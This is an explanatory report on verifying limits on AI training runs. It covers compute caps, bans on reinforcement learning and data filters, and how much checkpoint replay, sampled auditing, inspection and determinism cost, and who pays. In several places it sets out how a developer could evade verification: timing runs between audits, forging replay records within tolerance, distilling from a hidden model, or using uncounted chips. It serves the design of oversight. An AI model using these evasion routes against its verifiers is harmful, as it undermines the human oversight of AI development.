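# The cost of keeping a verified constraint in force throughout an AI training run, and who bears it

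## What a verified constraint on a training run is, and what it costs to keep

A training run is the computation that turns a large body of text, images or other data into an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process the data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer, the organisation that carries out the run, may promise to keep it within limits, such as a ceiling on total computing or a ban on training on certain material. Such a promise is a verified development constraint if an outside party, the verifier, can check that it holds. The verifier may be an auditor, a regulator or another state.

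Governments already attach legal consequences to the size of training runs. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) notes that both regimes depend on developers reporting their own figures.

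In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out an early, detailed plan for replacing that trust with checks. The precedent was nuclear inspection, since the same centrifuges can make fuel for reactors or bombs, much as the same chips can train harmless or dangerous models. The plan assumes a developer that might gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Much of the expense follows from that assumption, because a few log files are usually enough to reveal an honest mistake, while catching a well-funded cheat requires evidence that the cheat could not have fabricated.

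### The stages of a run

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient reference run. It is a 2024 model, well behind the frontier of late 2026, and its merit is that its figures are public. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion weights (also called parameters), 15.6 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word), and about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, reproduces the total:

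6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

At the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta got from each chip, the full set of chips would have to run without interruption for about 67 days. Published cost estimates for runs like this range from $60 million to $120 million, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues budget $100 million.

Work on such a model begins with data preparation. Meta's engineers gathered web text, removed duplicates, adult sites and pages full of personal information, and used small classifier models to find good prose, code and mathematics. They then chose the proportions of the data by training several small models on different mixtures and comparing the results. The developer therefore uses training compute before the main run starts.

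Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole dataset, takes up most of the computing. Meta split pre-training into a long initial phase, a phase on longer passages that used about 800 billion tokens, and a short final phase in which engineers reduced the size of each adjustment to the model to zero while using more of the best data.

Later training, or post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills. Many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Meta's engineers tried one such method but chose a simpler one that needed less compute, which they repeated over six rounds. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important to the strongest models, so the reference run is out of date in this respect.

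Developers evaluate the model throughout training by testing it on set tasks. When Meta's engineers lengthened the passages that the model could handle, they did it in six steps and moved on only after tests showed that it had adapted. The most important records from a run are checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and usually of the rest of the training state. Meta saved them so that the run could recover from crashes. A verifier wants checkpoints for another purpose, and may need the developer to keep more of them for longer.

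### Three constraints, and what a verifier would need to see

Suppose a developer accepts a cap of 4 × 10^25 operations, a ban on reinforcement learning, and a filter that keeps code for cyberattacks out of the training data. Shavit lists total compute, the share of reinforcement-learning steps, and the content of the dataset among the properties a verifier could establish by monitoring training. Each of these limits requires different evidence at each stage.

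| Stage | Compute cap | Ban on reinforcement learning | Data filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Chip time for trial models and for models that label or write data | How the developer trained any model that writes data | The filter, a fingerprint of the dataset, and a way to test samples of it |
| Pre-training | Model size, tokens processed, work repeated after crashes | The rule that updates the weights at each step | Evidence that every batch came from the fingerprinted dataset |
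| Later training | All rounds, including the generation of candidate answers | The training objective, and where any scores come from | New data in each round, including text that models wrote |
| Evaluation | Chip time for tests, if the cap counts it | Whether test scores feed back into training | Whether test material enters the training data |
| Storage of records | Logs that account for every chip | Checkpoints and the code that ran between them | The data itself, or enough of it to test later |

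Even the compute cap, which is a single number, requires someone to decide what counts toward it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute the developer uses upstream of the final system, largely to close the loophole of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Meta, for example, used its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to improve the smaller models in the family during post-training, so a cap that counted only a small model's own training would leave out most of the compute that went into it.

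A ban on one kind of training has to define what it covers. In each round of post-training, Meta had its model write between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt, then trained on the one that a scoring model rated highest. Most engineers would not call that reinforcement learning, but it has some of the same effects. Even a verifier with perfect records would need the ban's text to settle whether this method is covered.

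A developer who uses a data filter has to show that it did not train on the excluded data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that answers two questions about any piece of data, whether the developer trained on it and whether the developer really left it out. They claim protection against a false answer to the second question only when the verifier has access to both the training data and the model. Many developers would consider granting that access the greatest burden of verification.

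All of this concerns a run the developer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats undeclared computing as a separate problem, because a perfectly documented run proves little if the developer owns chips that nobody has counted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one answer, called compute accounting. A data centre registers what its chips do, lets a verifier test the register, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

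### Commitments, checkpoints and replay

The basic tool is the commitment, a short digital fingerprint that the developer computes from the data with a standard mathematical function and publishes early. Changing even one word of the data gives a different fingerprint, so the developer cannot swap the data later without detection. A Merkle tree takes fingerprints of fingerprints until a single short value covers an entire dataset. The developer can later reveal one item and show that it belongs to the tree while keeping the rest private.

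The verifier checks the commitments by replaying parts of the run. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure that divides the run into consecutive segments, each a fixed number of training steps. For every segment, the trainer records the starting checkpoint, the list of batches, and the final weights, then publishes a fingerprint of these records. A random draw then selects the segments to check. For each one, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, runs the same steps on the same data, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. The draw must come after the fingerprints are published, because a trainer who knew the selection beforehand could compute those segments honestly and invent the others. After the draw, the trainer may delete the records of unselected segments to save storage.

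Nobody proposes replaying the whole run, since that would cost as much as the original. Sampling statistics determine how large a sample is enough. Even a short replay needs more than the weights, so the checkpoints in *ReplayAudit* (2026) also hold the optimiser's running averages, which affect the next weight update, along with the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the dataset.

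Even an honest replay may give slightly different results from the original run. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *OVIG* (2026) lists differences in chips, low-level software and order of addition as reasons two honest parties may get different results. A developer can enforce determinism, meaning that the same computation gives exactly the same bits every time, but this slows the run. Otherwise the verifier has to accept a margin of error, and a careful cheat can try to keep any deviations within it.

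Attestation, the wider term, means a signed or otherwise checkable statement about what a computer did. The signature may come from confidential computing, which uses hardware that isolates a computation and certifies which software it loaded. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a design for privacy-protecting training, a protected processor recomputes sampled steps while an ordinary chip does most of the computation. If their results differ by more than the tolerance, the processor stops the run. Otherwise it releases the finished model with a certificate. Liu and Sharma instead use software that adds a signed record to a chain at every training step. They assume that the trainer cannot forge the behaviour of the program that signs.

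A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it, could in principle replace much of this trust. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to the model design, the dataset, the initial weights and the limits themselves before training starts. For a compute cap, a public counter then adds up the operations:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ the cap

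Here f(t) is the compute used in step t and F(t) is the running total. No valid proof exists once the total passes the cap. The same design could include a ban on reinforcement learning among its committed limits. But so far it covers only pre-training, and a developer would be far more likely to break that ban after pre-training ends.

### Continuous attestation and periodic audits

Under continuous attestation, the developer produces evidence throughout the run, whether or not anyone examines each piece. A periodic audit is an examination at set dates or after set events. The two can overlap, since a quarterly auditor may use records that the run generated every second. However, an auditor cannot later create a fingerprint that nobody took during the run.

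Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend deep periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring for whatever changes fast. Their advice is mainly about companies and the systems those companies operate, but a training run changes at least as quickly. During Llama 3's pre-training, Meta's engineers raised the share of non-English text, added mathematics and recent web pages, and cut back data they had come to consider low quality. Over one 54-day stretch the run stopped 466 times, more than eight times a day. Hardware faults caused most of the stops, but 47 were planned, some of them for changes to settings or to the dataset. These changes were not improper, but an auditor who approved the data on the first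 day would have approved a mixture that Meta later changed.

A check at the end of training can also miss violations. The finished weights show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens it processed, and the rule of thumb requires both numbers. Training the same model on twice the text would double the compute without changing the size of the file. Forbidden data may leave no readable trace, because current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not reliable enough for verification, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* acknowledges. A developer could also train one model with reinforcement learning for a week, train an approved model on the first model's outputs, and present only the approved one.

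Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often stand in for tools that do not exist yet, so continuous technical evidence is not the only way to close the gap. Using inspections instead replaces machine costs with inspectors' wages and puts the developer's secrets at greater risk.

### What it costs, and to whom

The developer's most visible cost is computing and storage. Computing fingerprints and using slower deterministic arithmetic add chip time, and checkpoints take up disk space. One copy of the reference model's weights, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. The usual measure is overhead, the extra resources as a share of what the unchecked run would use. On the reference run, each percentage point of overhead costs about $1 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a single-digit percentage overhead for their own design,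 which nobody has yet built at that scale.

Engineering effort comes earlier and is harder to measure. Engineers have to make the training code repeatable, connect it to the logging system and keep both working whenever the plan changes. Much of this work is the same for small and large runs, so it is probably a greater burden for smaller developers.

Delay can cost more than the checking. The chips in a large run work in sync, and Shavit points out that when one pauses to save a snapshot, the rest may have to wait. Stopping the reference run for a full day would waste roughly $1.5 million if the budget is spread evenly over 67 days. The developer may also lose customers by releasing the model later, and its accounts won't show that loss.

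Verification also puts secrecy at risk, because replaying a segment requires the weights, data and code, which are what a rival would most like to steal. The developer can protect them with zero-knowledge proofs, with a data centre that both sides guard, or by letting a few auditors read documents on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Each protection trades that risk for extra computing, equipment or staff time, so a low overhead figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the verifier got to see.

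The verifier also has to pay for equipment and staff. Baker and colleagues describe devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, and small trusted clusters for analysing the results. Shavit estimated in 2023 that, with ten million chips to watch, about 232 inspectors could catch any rule-breaking run of around 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

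Whoever pays one of these bills does not necessarily bear the cost. Economists use the term "incidence" for where a cost finally falls. In an auditee-pays arrangement, the audited company hires and pays its own auditor, but it may recover the money through higher prices, so that its customers bear the cost, or accept lower profits, so that its shareholders do. If a public agency does the checking, taxpayers pay, although the developer still has to provide engineers and storage and wait for the checks. Who pays also affects how strict the audit is. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to auditee-pays because an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to go easy on the client. The harm from a lenient audit then falls on people who relied on the constraint but were never billed for the audit.

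## How much checking is needed, and how continuous checking compares with periodic audits

A verifier pays for every step it replays, so the size of the sample largely decides the size of its bill. Suppose a developer broke the rule in a fraction f of the training steps. If the verifier picks one step at random, it lands on an honest step, and so misses the violation, with probability 1 − f. If it picks n steps independently, it misses every time with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one bad step is therefore

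P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

which gives the number of checks for any desired confidence:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

To detect a violation that affects 1% of the steps with 95% confidence, the verifier needs 299 checks (298.07, rounded up). The length of the run does not appear in the formula, so 299 checks are enough for a run of ten thousand steps, where they cover 3% of the total, or a run of a million, where they cover 0.03%. (Never checking the same step twice reduces the number for the shorter run to about 294.) In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of steps affected. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about half as many more, for a total of 459 in this example.

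*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a customer can use random sampling to check that a storage company still has the customer's data. The company has to store all the data but proves only that it holds a random set of blocks, and the customer needs a small, constant amount of information to check the proof.

The same division of costs applies to training runs. The developer cannot know which steps the verifier will sample, so it has to record all of them. A run twice as long needs twice as many records, but the verifier still makes only 299 checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that relies on this split, in which equipment in the data centre captures evidence continuously and the verifier later evaluates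 random samples of it.

Storing fewer checkpoints makes replay more expensive, because each replay has to start from a checkpoint and cover a whole segment. A run of a million steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 10,000 segments, and replaying about 300 of them repeats 3% of the run, or roughly $3 million of computing on the reference run. But storing 10,000 copies of the reference model's weights alone, without the rest of the training state, takes 8.1 petabytes. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, storage falls to a tenth, but the verifier must replay about a quarter of the run to get the same confidence. Drawing segments every day reduces the storage needed, since the developer can delete unselected records sooner. The choice also matters politically. Shavit expected developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and pointed to evidence from arms control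 that the strictest verification can make compliance less likely.

The figure of 299 also depends on the violation being a fixed share of the run. A developer who wants to slip a small set of forbidden documents into a million-step run might need only 100 steps. That makes f 0.01%, so 95% confidence takes nearly 30,000 checks. Sampling therefore requires far more checks to enforce a rule that can be broken in a few steps than one that takes many steps to break.

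Finally, the formula assumes that a check always detects a bad step when it lands on one. If a check misses with probability β, the effective fraction shrinks to f × (1 − β), so a test that works half the time needs 598 checks instead of 299. Even 598 is optimistic, because it assumes the misses are independent. If a developer can forge records that fool the test every time, more sampling won't catch the forgery. Shavit took this risk seriously because other researchers had already published forgeries that passed an early replay test, and a determined cheat might spend more on a forgery than on the original run.

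### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

Shavit's 2023 plan applied the same arithmetic to chips. Software built into each AI chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and keep a fingerprint of the copy. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to produce a training record that explained it. Refusing to do so would count as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Inspecting a single chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

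Let H be the size of the run in operations, a the operations one chip performs in a day, T the length of the run in days and C the total number of chips. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips. If chips save r snapshots a day on average, and inspectors sample once in every period of T days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part and has a snapshot to show for it is

q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−rT))

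and q takes the place of f in the sampling formula.

A 30-day run of 10^25 operations requires about 1,290 chips (H/(aT)) if each is three times as fast as an H100. If the world has ten million chips, that is one in 7,800. Finding one of them with 90% probability takes about 19,000 inspections a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumed that one inspector could handle 1,000 chips a year, which gives the figure of 232 inspectors used in the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

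The cost of inspection rises as the stock of chips grows, because the size of the forbidden run is fixed. To catch a run the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, inspectors would need to sample 29 chips a year from an owner of a thousand, about 3,000 from an owner of 100,000, and about 300,000 from a stock of ten million. Larger runs are easier to find, and one with fifty times PaLM's computing would take only about 6,000 inspections in the same stock of ten million. The ten million figure was a projection, more than five times the world's stock in 2022. If the stock were three times larger, the plan would need about 700 inspectors, unless governments also raised the threshold.

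Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer raises a cheat's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%, because inspectors come back and sample the same chips again. Splitting a run among several owners works better, since each owner's share may be too small to find. Inspectors can counter this by treating all owners' chips as one pool, which is why the estimate covers the whole world.

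The plan is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that verification need not take an impractical number of inspectors. It counted only inspectors, not the cost of new chip features, stored records or secure computers for the replays. It also depended on a reliable way to tell a real training record from a forged one, which Shavit left as an open problem. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart still judged that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, however, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

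### How long a violation lasts before someone finds it

A verifier can spread its work over time in three broad ways.

| Regime | Time to detection | Fixed cost | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording, continuous checking | Almost immediate | Recording the whole run, plus computing to check every step | Tiny for an automatic counter; for replay, the full price of the step |
| Continuous recording, sampled checking | Days or weeks, depending on the sampling rate | Recording the whole run | One replayed segment |
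| Periodic audits alone | Half the interval on average, and up to a whole interval; possibly never for a short run | Low between audits | High: a team of people, on site, reconstructing past events |

Checking everything makes sense for a compute cap, which a running counter can enforce, but not for rules that require replay.

Checking a sample of segments costs much less than checking all of them, but it takes longer to find a violation. If 1% of segments contain a violation and the verifier samples ten a day, finding one will take 100 draws, or ten days, on average. After 30 days, the chance of having found one passes 95%.

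Periodic audits without continuous records work much less well for training runs, because the runs are short. A 90-day run can start in January, a week after the yearly audit, and end in April, long before the next one. A 90-day run with a random start date has a 75% chance of falling entirely between two yearly audits. A developer who chooses the start date can make sure it does, and could still fit the run between audits only 91 days apart.

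A violation that continues indefinitely, such as a permanently unreported cluster of chips, will still be under way at the next audit. If it begins at a random time, that audit comes on average half an interval later, or six months under yearly audits. But a developer who knows the audit schedule will begin the day after the auditors leave and have a full year before the next audit.

Surprise visits help, and Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give the size of the benefit. They consider a year that ends with a thorough inspection and has k smaller visits in between. If the violator can see the visits and react to them, the inspector does best to space them evenly, and the violation lasts 1/(k + 1) of the year. If the visits are secret and their timing is random, the expected duration is shorter:

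| Visits between yearly inspections | Violator sees the visits | Visits are secret and random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days |
| 2 | 122 days | 78 days |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days |

The mathematician Harvey Diamond worked out the secret schedule in 1982, originally for inspecting machines that might fail. With one visit, the inspector draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and goes when a fraction 1 − e^(−U) of the year has passed. The visit therefore never falls in the last 37% of the year, when the final inspection is close enough to limit the damage anyway. With many visits, secrecy almost halves the number required. Reducing the expected duration to a week takes 52 visible visits or 26 secret ones. Continuous recording makes this reduction easier to achieve, because a developer will almost certainly notice inspectors on site but may not notice someone examining its records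 remotely.

These figures assume that the year-end inspection always finds the violation, although a training run may leave no trace. They also assume that each day of delay is equally bad. Avenhaus and Krieger describe an alternative in which the inspector wins only by finding the violation before a critical time. The IAEA sets such times according to how long it takes to turn nuclear material into weapon parts: seven days for metallic plutonium, a year for low-enriched uranium. The equivalent deadline for a forbidden model is probably the end of training because, as Shavit notes, anyone with the finished weights can copy them undetectably. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) likewise want detection before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. By that standard, a yearly audit of a 90-day run usually comes too late, however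 good the auditors are, while ten random draws a day are usually enough.

### When cheating stops paying

A verifier can deter violations without catching every one, as long as a potential violator expects to lose more than it gains. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, prompted by arms control. Their models, called inspection games, pit an inspector with limited resources against a party that may gain by breaking a rule and plans its violation with the inspector in mind. Melvin Dresher published what was probably the first in 1962, and suggested checking a nuclear test ban as one use for it. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), also covers applications to accounting, insurance and pollution control.

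Let p be the chance of detection, L the penalty and G the gain from cheating. If the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, cheating is a losing bet when

p × L > G

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses a milder version, in which a cheat who is caught pays the penalty and also loses the gain. The condition becomes p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G/(G + L). Combining each condition with the sampling formula shows how much checking a larger penalty can replace. The table again assumes a violation that affects 1% of the steps.

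| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Checks needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Checks needed if the cheat loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No number is enough | 110 |
| 1 | No number is enough | 69 |
| 2 | 69 | 41 |
| 5 | 23 | 19 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 |

If the penalty is ten times the gain from a violation, about ten checks are enough to deter it, although the verifier would catch a violation only one time in ten. Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if it makes compliance the potential violator's best choice, and efficient if it does so at the lowest cost. At the same penalty, a verifier that insists on 95% confidence of catching a violation would run about thirty times as many checks as deterrence requires.

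Avenhaus illustrates the trade-off with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. Passengers have no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors would have to check one passenger in twenty, and doubling the fine would halve the number of checks needed. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that if they checked everyone, everyone would pay and there would be no fines. A verifier that depended on fines would likewise lose its income once its checks deterred violations.

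Timing matters for deterrence too. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. With three visits over twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain from violating, a violator can expect to net 55% of that gain. Adding a fourth visit reduces this to 42%, while doubling the penalty instead reduces it slightly further, to 40%.

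The violator still has the advantage because it can wait until the inspector has used the last visit, then break the rule in the remaining months without risking an inspection. A contract that allows exactly four audits a year has this weakness, which a fixed daily chance of a check avoids. Von Stengel also builds on Michael Maschler's 1966 result that an inspector does better by publicly committing to a random schedule, because the other side then complies as long as any visits remain. In practice, the verifier should announce the probability of a check but not the dates.

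A verifier can hold a deposit that the developer forfeits if a check fails, as *OVIG* does, instead of threatening a fine. This removes any doubt about whether the developer will pay, but tying up $500 million for three months at 5% interest costs about $6 million, or 6% of the reference run's budget. For a developer that size, replaying 3% of the run would be cheaper.

### Where penalties cannot replace checks

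The top rows of the table show that if a cheat keeps its gain and the penalty is capped at or below that gain, even certain detection will not deter it. Laws often cap fines, and a company cannot pay more than it owns, while the gain from being first with a powerful model could be very large. Nobody can measure that gain in advance, so a regulator can't be sure which row applies. Between states, there may be no court to impose a fine, so the penalty is whatever the other side is willing to do, perhaps abandoning the agreement.

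The deterrence condition also leaves out the harm to everyone else, because it compares only the developer's gain with the developer's loss. A fine paid afterwards can't recover a model that someone has already copied. To prevent harm of that kind, the verifier needs a high chance of catching the violation in time, which again requires the 299 checks. Ten checks may also fail to deter a developer that misjudges the odds or doesn't expect to be around to pay.

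More checks also raise the risk of a false accusation. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest step, for instance because of rounding differences between chips. Over 299 checks, an honest developer has a 95% chance of at least one false flag. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a false-flag rate below about one in 5,800 per check. The verifier can lower the rate by tolerating larger deviations, but it will then miss more real violations and need a larger sample.

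In Avenhaus's model, false alarms harm both the inspector and the developer, and this undermines steady compliance. An inspector who expects honesty would rather skip the check than risk a false alarm, and once the inspector stops checking, the developer again has an incentive to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can restore compliance by announcing in advance how strict the test will be and then always applying it. The announcement has to be credible, and the remaining false alarms still harm honest developers.

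Large penalties make false positives more serious. No developer would accept a $500 million penalty based on a test that sometimes flags honest work, so before imposing one, the verifier needs to replay the flagged work again, perhaps on different hardware, and have people investigate anything that still fails to match. At a 1% error rate, 299 checks of an honest run produce about three false positives. A verifier that cuts the sample to ten checks because the penalty is high will get far fewer, but will have to investigate each one much more thoroughly.

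## Measured costs of logging and replaying training

A verifier can either require a replayed segment to match the original exactly or accept small differences. Researchers have measured the overhead of both, mostly on small models and a few chips.

### Replaying a segment

Most replay schemes descend from an early one called proof-of-learning, and their stages need different amounts of computing and storage. Fingerprinting the dataset takes one pass over the data, while saving and fingerprinting checkpoints takes storage and some chip time. Randomly choosing which segments to replay takes almost no computing. Replaying a segment takes the verifier about as much computing as the original training did, plus loading time. Comparing the two results takes little computing, but any dispute will start at this step.

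For the comparison, *SciCheck* divides the gap between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the segment:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the starting checkpoint, w′ is the recorded end and ŵ is the verifier's own result. The value is 0 if ŵ matches w′ exactly, and 1 if the developer skipped the segment and submitted w as w′. The verifier rejects any value above a chosen tolerance, which depends on how repeatable the training is.

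### The price of exact repetition

Replays differ mainly because of rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, while adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A GPU, the kind of chip that most developers train on, splits a long sum among thousands of threads and may combine their results in whatever order they finish. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit can spread through the whole model.

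Developers can force a fixed order, at some cost in speed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, with and without deterministic settings:

| Length of each passage (tokens) | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

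Most of the slowdown comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the passage. Its backward pass, which works out how the weights should change, takes 23–82% longer in deterministic mode, and the increase grows with the length of the passage. The whole training step slows much less because this calculation is a small part of it, probably about 9% at the longest length tested. Fixing the order of additions in matrix multiplication added only about 0.8%, and fixing it in communication between the chips added almost nothing.

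In *DASH* (2026), Xinwei Qiang and colleagues reschedule the attention work so that it runs up to 1.28 times as fast as the existing deterministic mode. If that gain held in the worst case, it would cut an 82% penalty to about 42%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want a penalty below 5% for passages of 8,000 tokens or more, and consider reaching that target the most valuable engineering improvement available.

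It is hard to say which row of the table best fits a frontier run. At any given passage length, attention takes up a smaller share of the time in a larger model, which should help. But Meta eventually trained Llama 3 on passages of about 128,000 tokens, sixteen times as long as the longest in the test.

The test also used the easiest way of dividing a model among chips. Large runs usually add tensor parallelism, which splits single multiplications across several chips and has them add their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's fast method for this addition stops giving repeatable results once the messages exceed 128 megabytes. The two repeatable alternatives lose 64% and 89% of communication speed. The faster one could add 6–10% to the time each step takes, or much less if the chips can compute while they wait for messages. Nobody has settled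 this with a full training test, so 8.2% is not an upper limit.

### Whether determinism freezes the software

Slower training may turn out to be a smaller burden than restrictions on software updates. One objection to exact replay is that it freezes the developer's entire software stack, since any update might change the last digits of computed results and force engineers to test everything again.

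AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to training on the company's chips, largely supports the objection. Engineers can turn on deterministic mode with a single setting, but exact repetition generally also requires the same number of chips, the same division of work among them and the same library versions. Zhang, Ding and colleagues add that different generations of chip, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, use different instructions and so produce different results. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explicitly requires the developer to commit in advance to a chip model, a version of the attention software and a particular multiplication algorithm. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped more than eight times a day, and restarting it on a different number of chips could have prevented exact repetition.

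The usual reply is that two AI companies, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, have already made their systems deterministic at little cost. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the better example. Its technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, devotes a section to fast deterministic software, and *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) describes some of the work involved. A standard way of speeding up attention changes the order of additions, so the engineers replaced it with a pair of specialised programs. They also turned off the compiler's arithmetic shortcuts by default and specified how it should lay out data, so that sums exactly match those from hand-written code. DeepSeek wanted repeatability for its own reasons, such as finding bugs and keeping post-training consistent. A developer with such reasons has already paid for much of what a verifier would ask for, but the work required expert engineers whom a smaller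 company may not have.

Thinking Machines provides weaker evidence, because the demonstration it published in September 2025 concerned inference (running a finished model) rather than training. As Willison (2025) summarises it, answers vary mainly because a server processes requests in groups whose size depends on how busy the server is. The company released software that removes this effect and showed it working on a model with 8 billion parameters. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for this software and 34.35% for LMSYS's own improved version.

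These figures also matter for training, because in reinforcement learning the model generates the answers it learns from. LMSYS used its version to train an 8-billion-parameter model twice and got identical training curves. If generating answers takes half the time of such a run, a 34% slowdown in generation makes the whole run about 17% longer, well above any pre-training figure in the table.

DeepSeek's work is good evidence that a fixed setup can reproduce its results exactly without becoming impractically slow, while AMD's warning is about what happens when the setup changes, so the two only partly conflict. A developer could still update its software during a run if it archived every version, recorded when it switched, and kept matching chips available for replay. At each switch, its engineers would have to confirm that the new version also reproduces its results exactly. This would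 be a smaller burden than a complete freeze, but it would recur with every update, and there seems to be no published estimate of the staff time involved.

### Allowing for small differences

The alternative is to let training vary and measure how much variation honest training produces. *OVIG* does this for companies that pay someone else to train a model. Before the run, the method repeats short stretches of honest training on several types of GPU and records how much the results differ. It compares gradients, the corrections computed at each step, because a small manipulation can go unnoticed among differences between weights. The allowed difference is three times the largest differences found in honest training. After the run, a committee of five replays randomly chosen intervals and votes.

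For the cost test, the researchers trained 24.9 million weights of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion, on a single consumer GPU. They used the timings to model a run of a million steps. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, the costs were:

| Share of run audited | Added computing | Committee's cost | Deposit required from the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
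| 5% | 14.3% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $18.60 | $181 |

Auditing 5% of the run adds more than 5% to its compute because all five members replay the same intervals. If replaying takes as much compute as training, the five replays together should add about 25%. Judging by the paper's other figures, renting the GPU for the whole run would cost roughly $24, and $6.20 is about a quarter of that. The true overhead may therefore be nearer 25% than the reported 14.3%. With a single trusted verifier, it would be closer to 5%.

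The deposits in the table all equal about $24 divided by the share audited, plus the committee's cost. They are just large enough to deter a trainer who wants to save the price of the computing and whose chance of being caught is proportional to the share audited. Even so, a 5% audit needs a deposit of about twenty times the cost of the run, or $2 billion for the $100 million reference run. *OVIG*'s formula has a term for other gains from cheating, such as a more powerful model, but the published deposits include almost nothing for them.

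Checkpoint spacing greatly affects both storage and computing. Saving a checkpoint after every step would take 90.6 tebibytes, compared with 46.5 gibibytes for one every 2,000 steps. It would also raise the total computing for a 5% audit to more than sixteen times that of the unchecked run, because of the time spent fingerprinting, loading and authenticating the checkpoints. The test used a simple optimiser that keeps no running averages. The Adam optimiser, common in language-model training, keeps two for each weight and would roughly triple the storage.

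Wide spacing is safe only if the comparison can still detect a small manipulation after thousands of steps. The researchers tried to change a model's answers to chosen inputs while keeping each replayed interval within the allowed limits. None of these attacks succeeded against *OVIG*, but all of them passed a proof-of-learning check based on total distance between weights on the same language model at 2,000-step intervals. The researchers also compared *OVIG* with an earlier method that records rounding decisions so that different chips can reproduce a run exactly. The earlier method had 4.75 times the verification overhead and needed over 1,100 times the storage.

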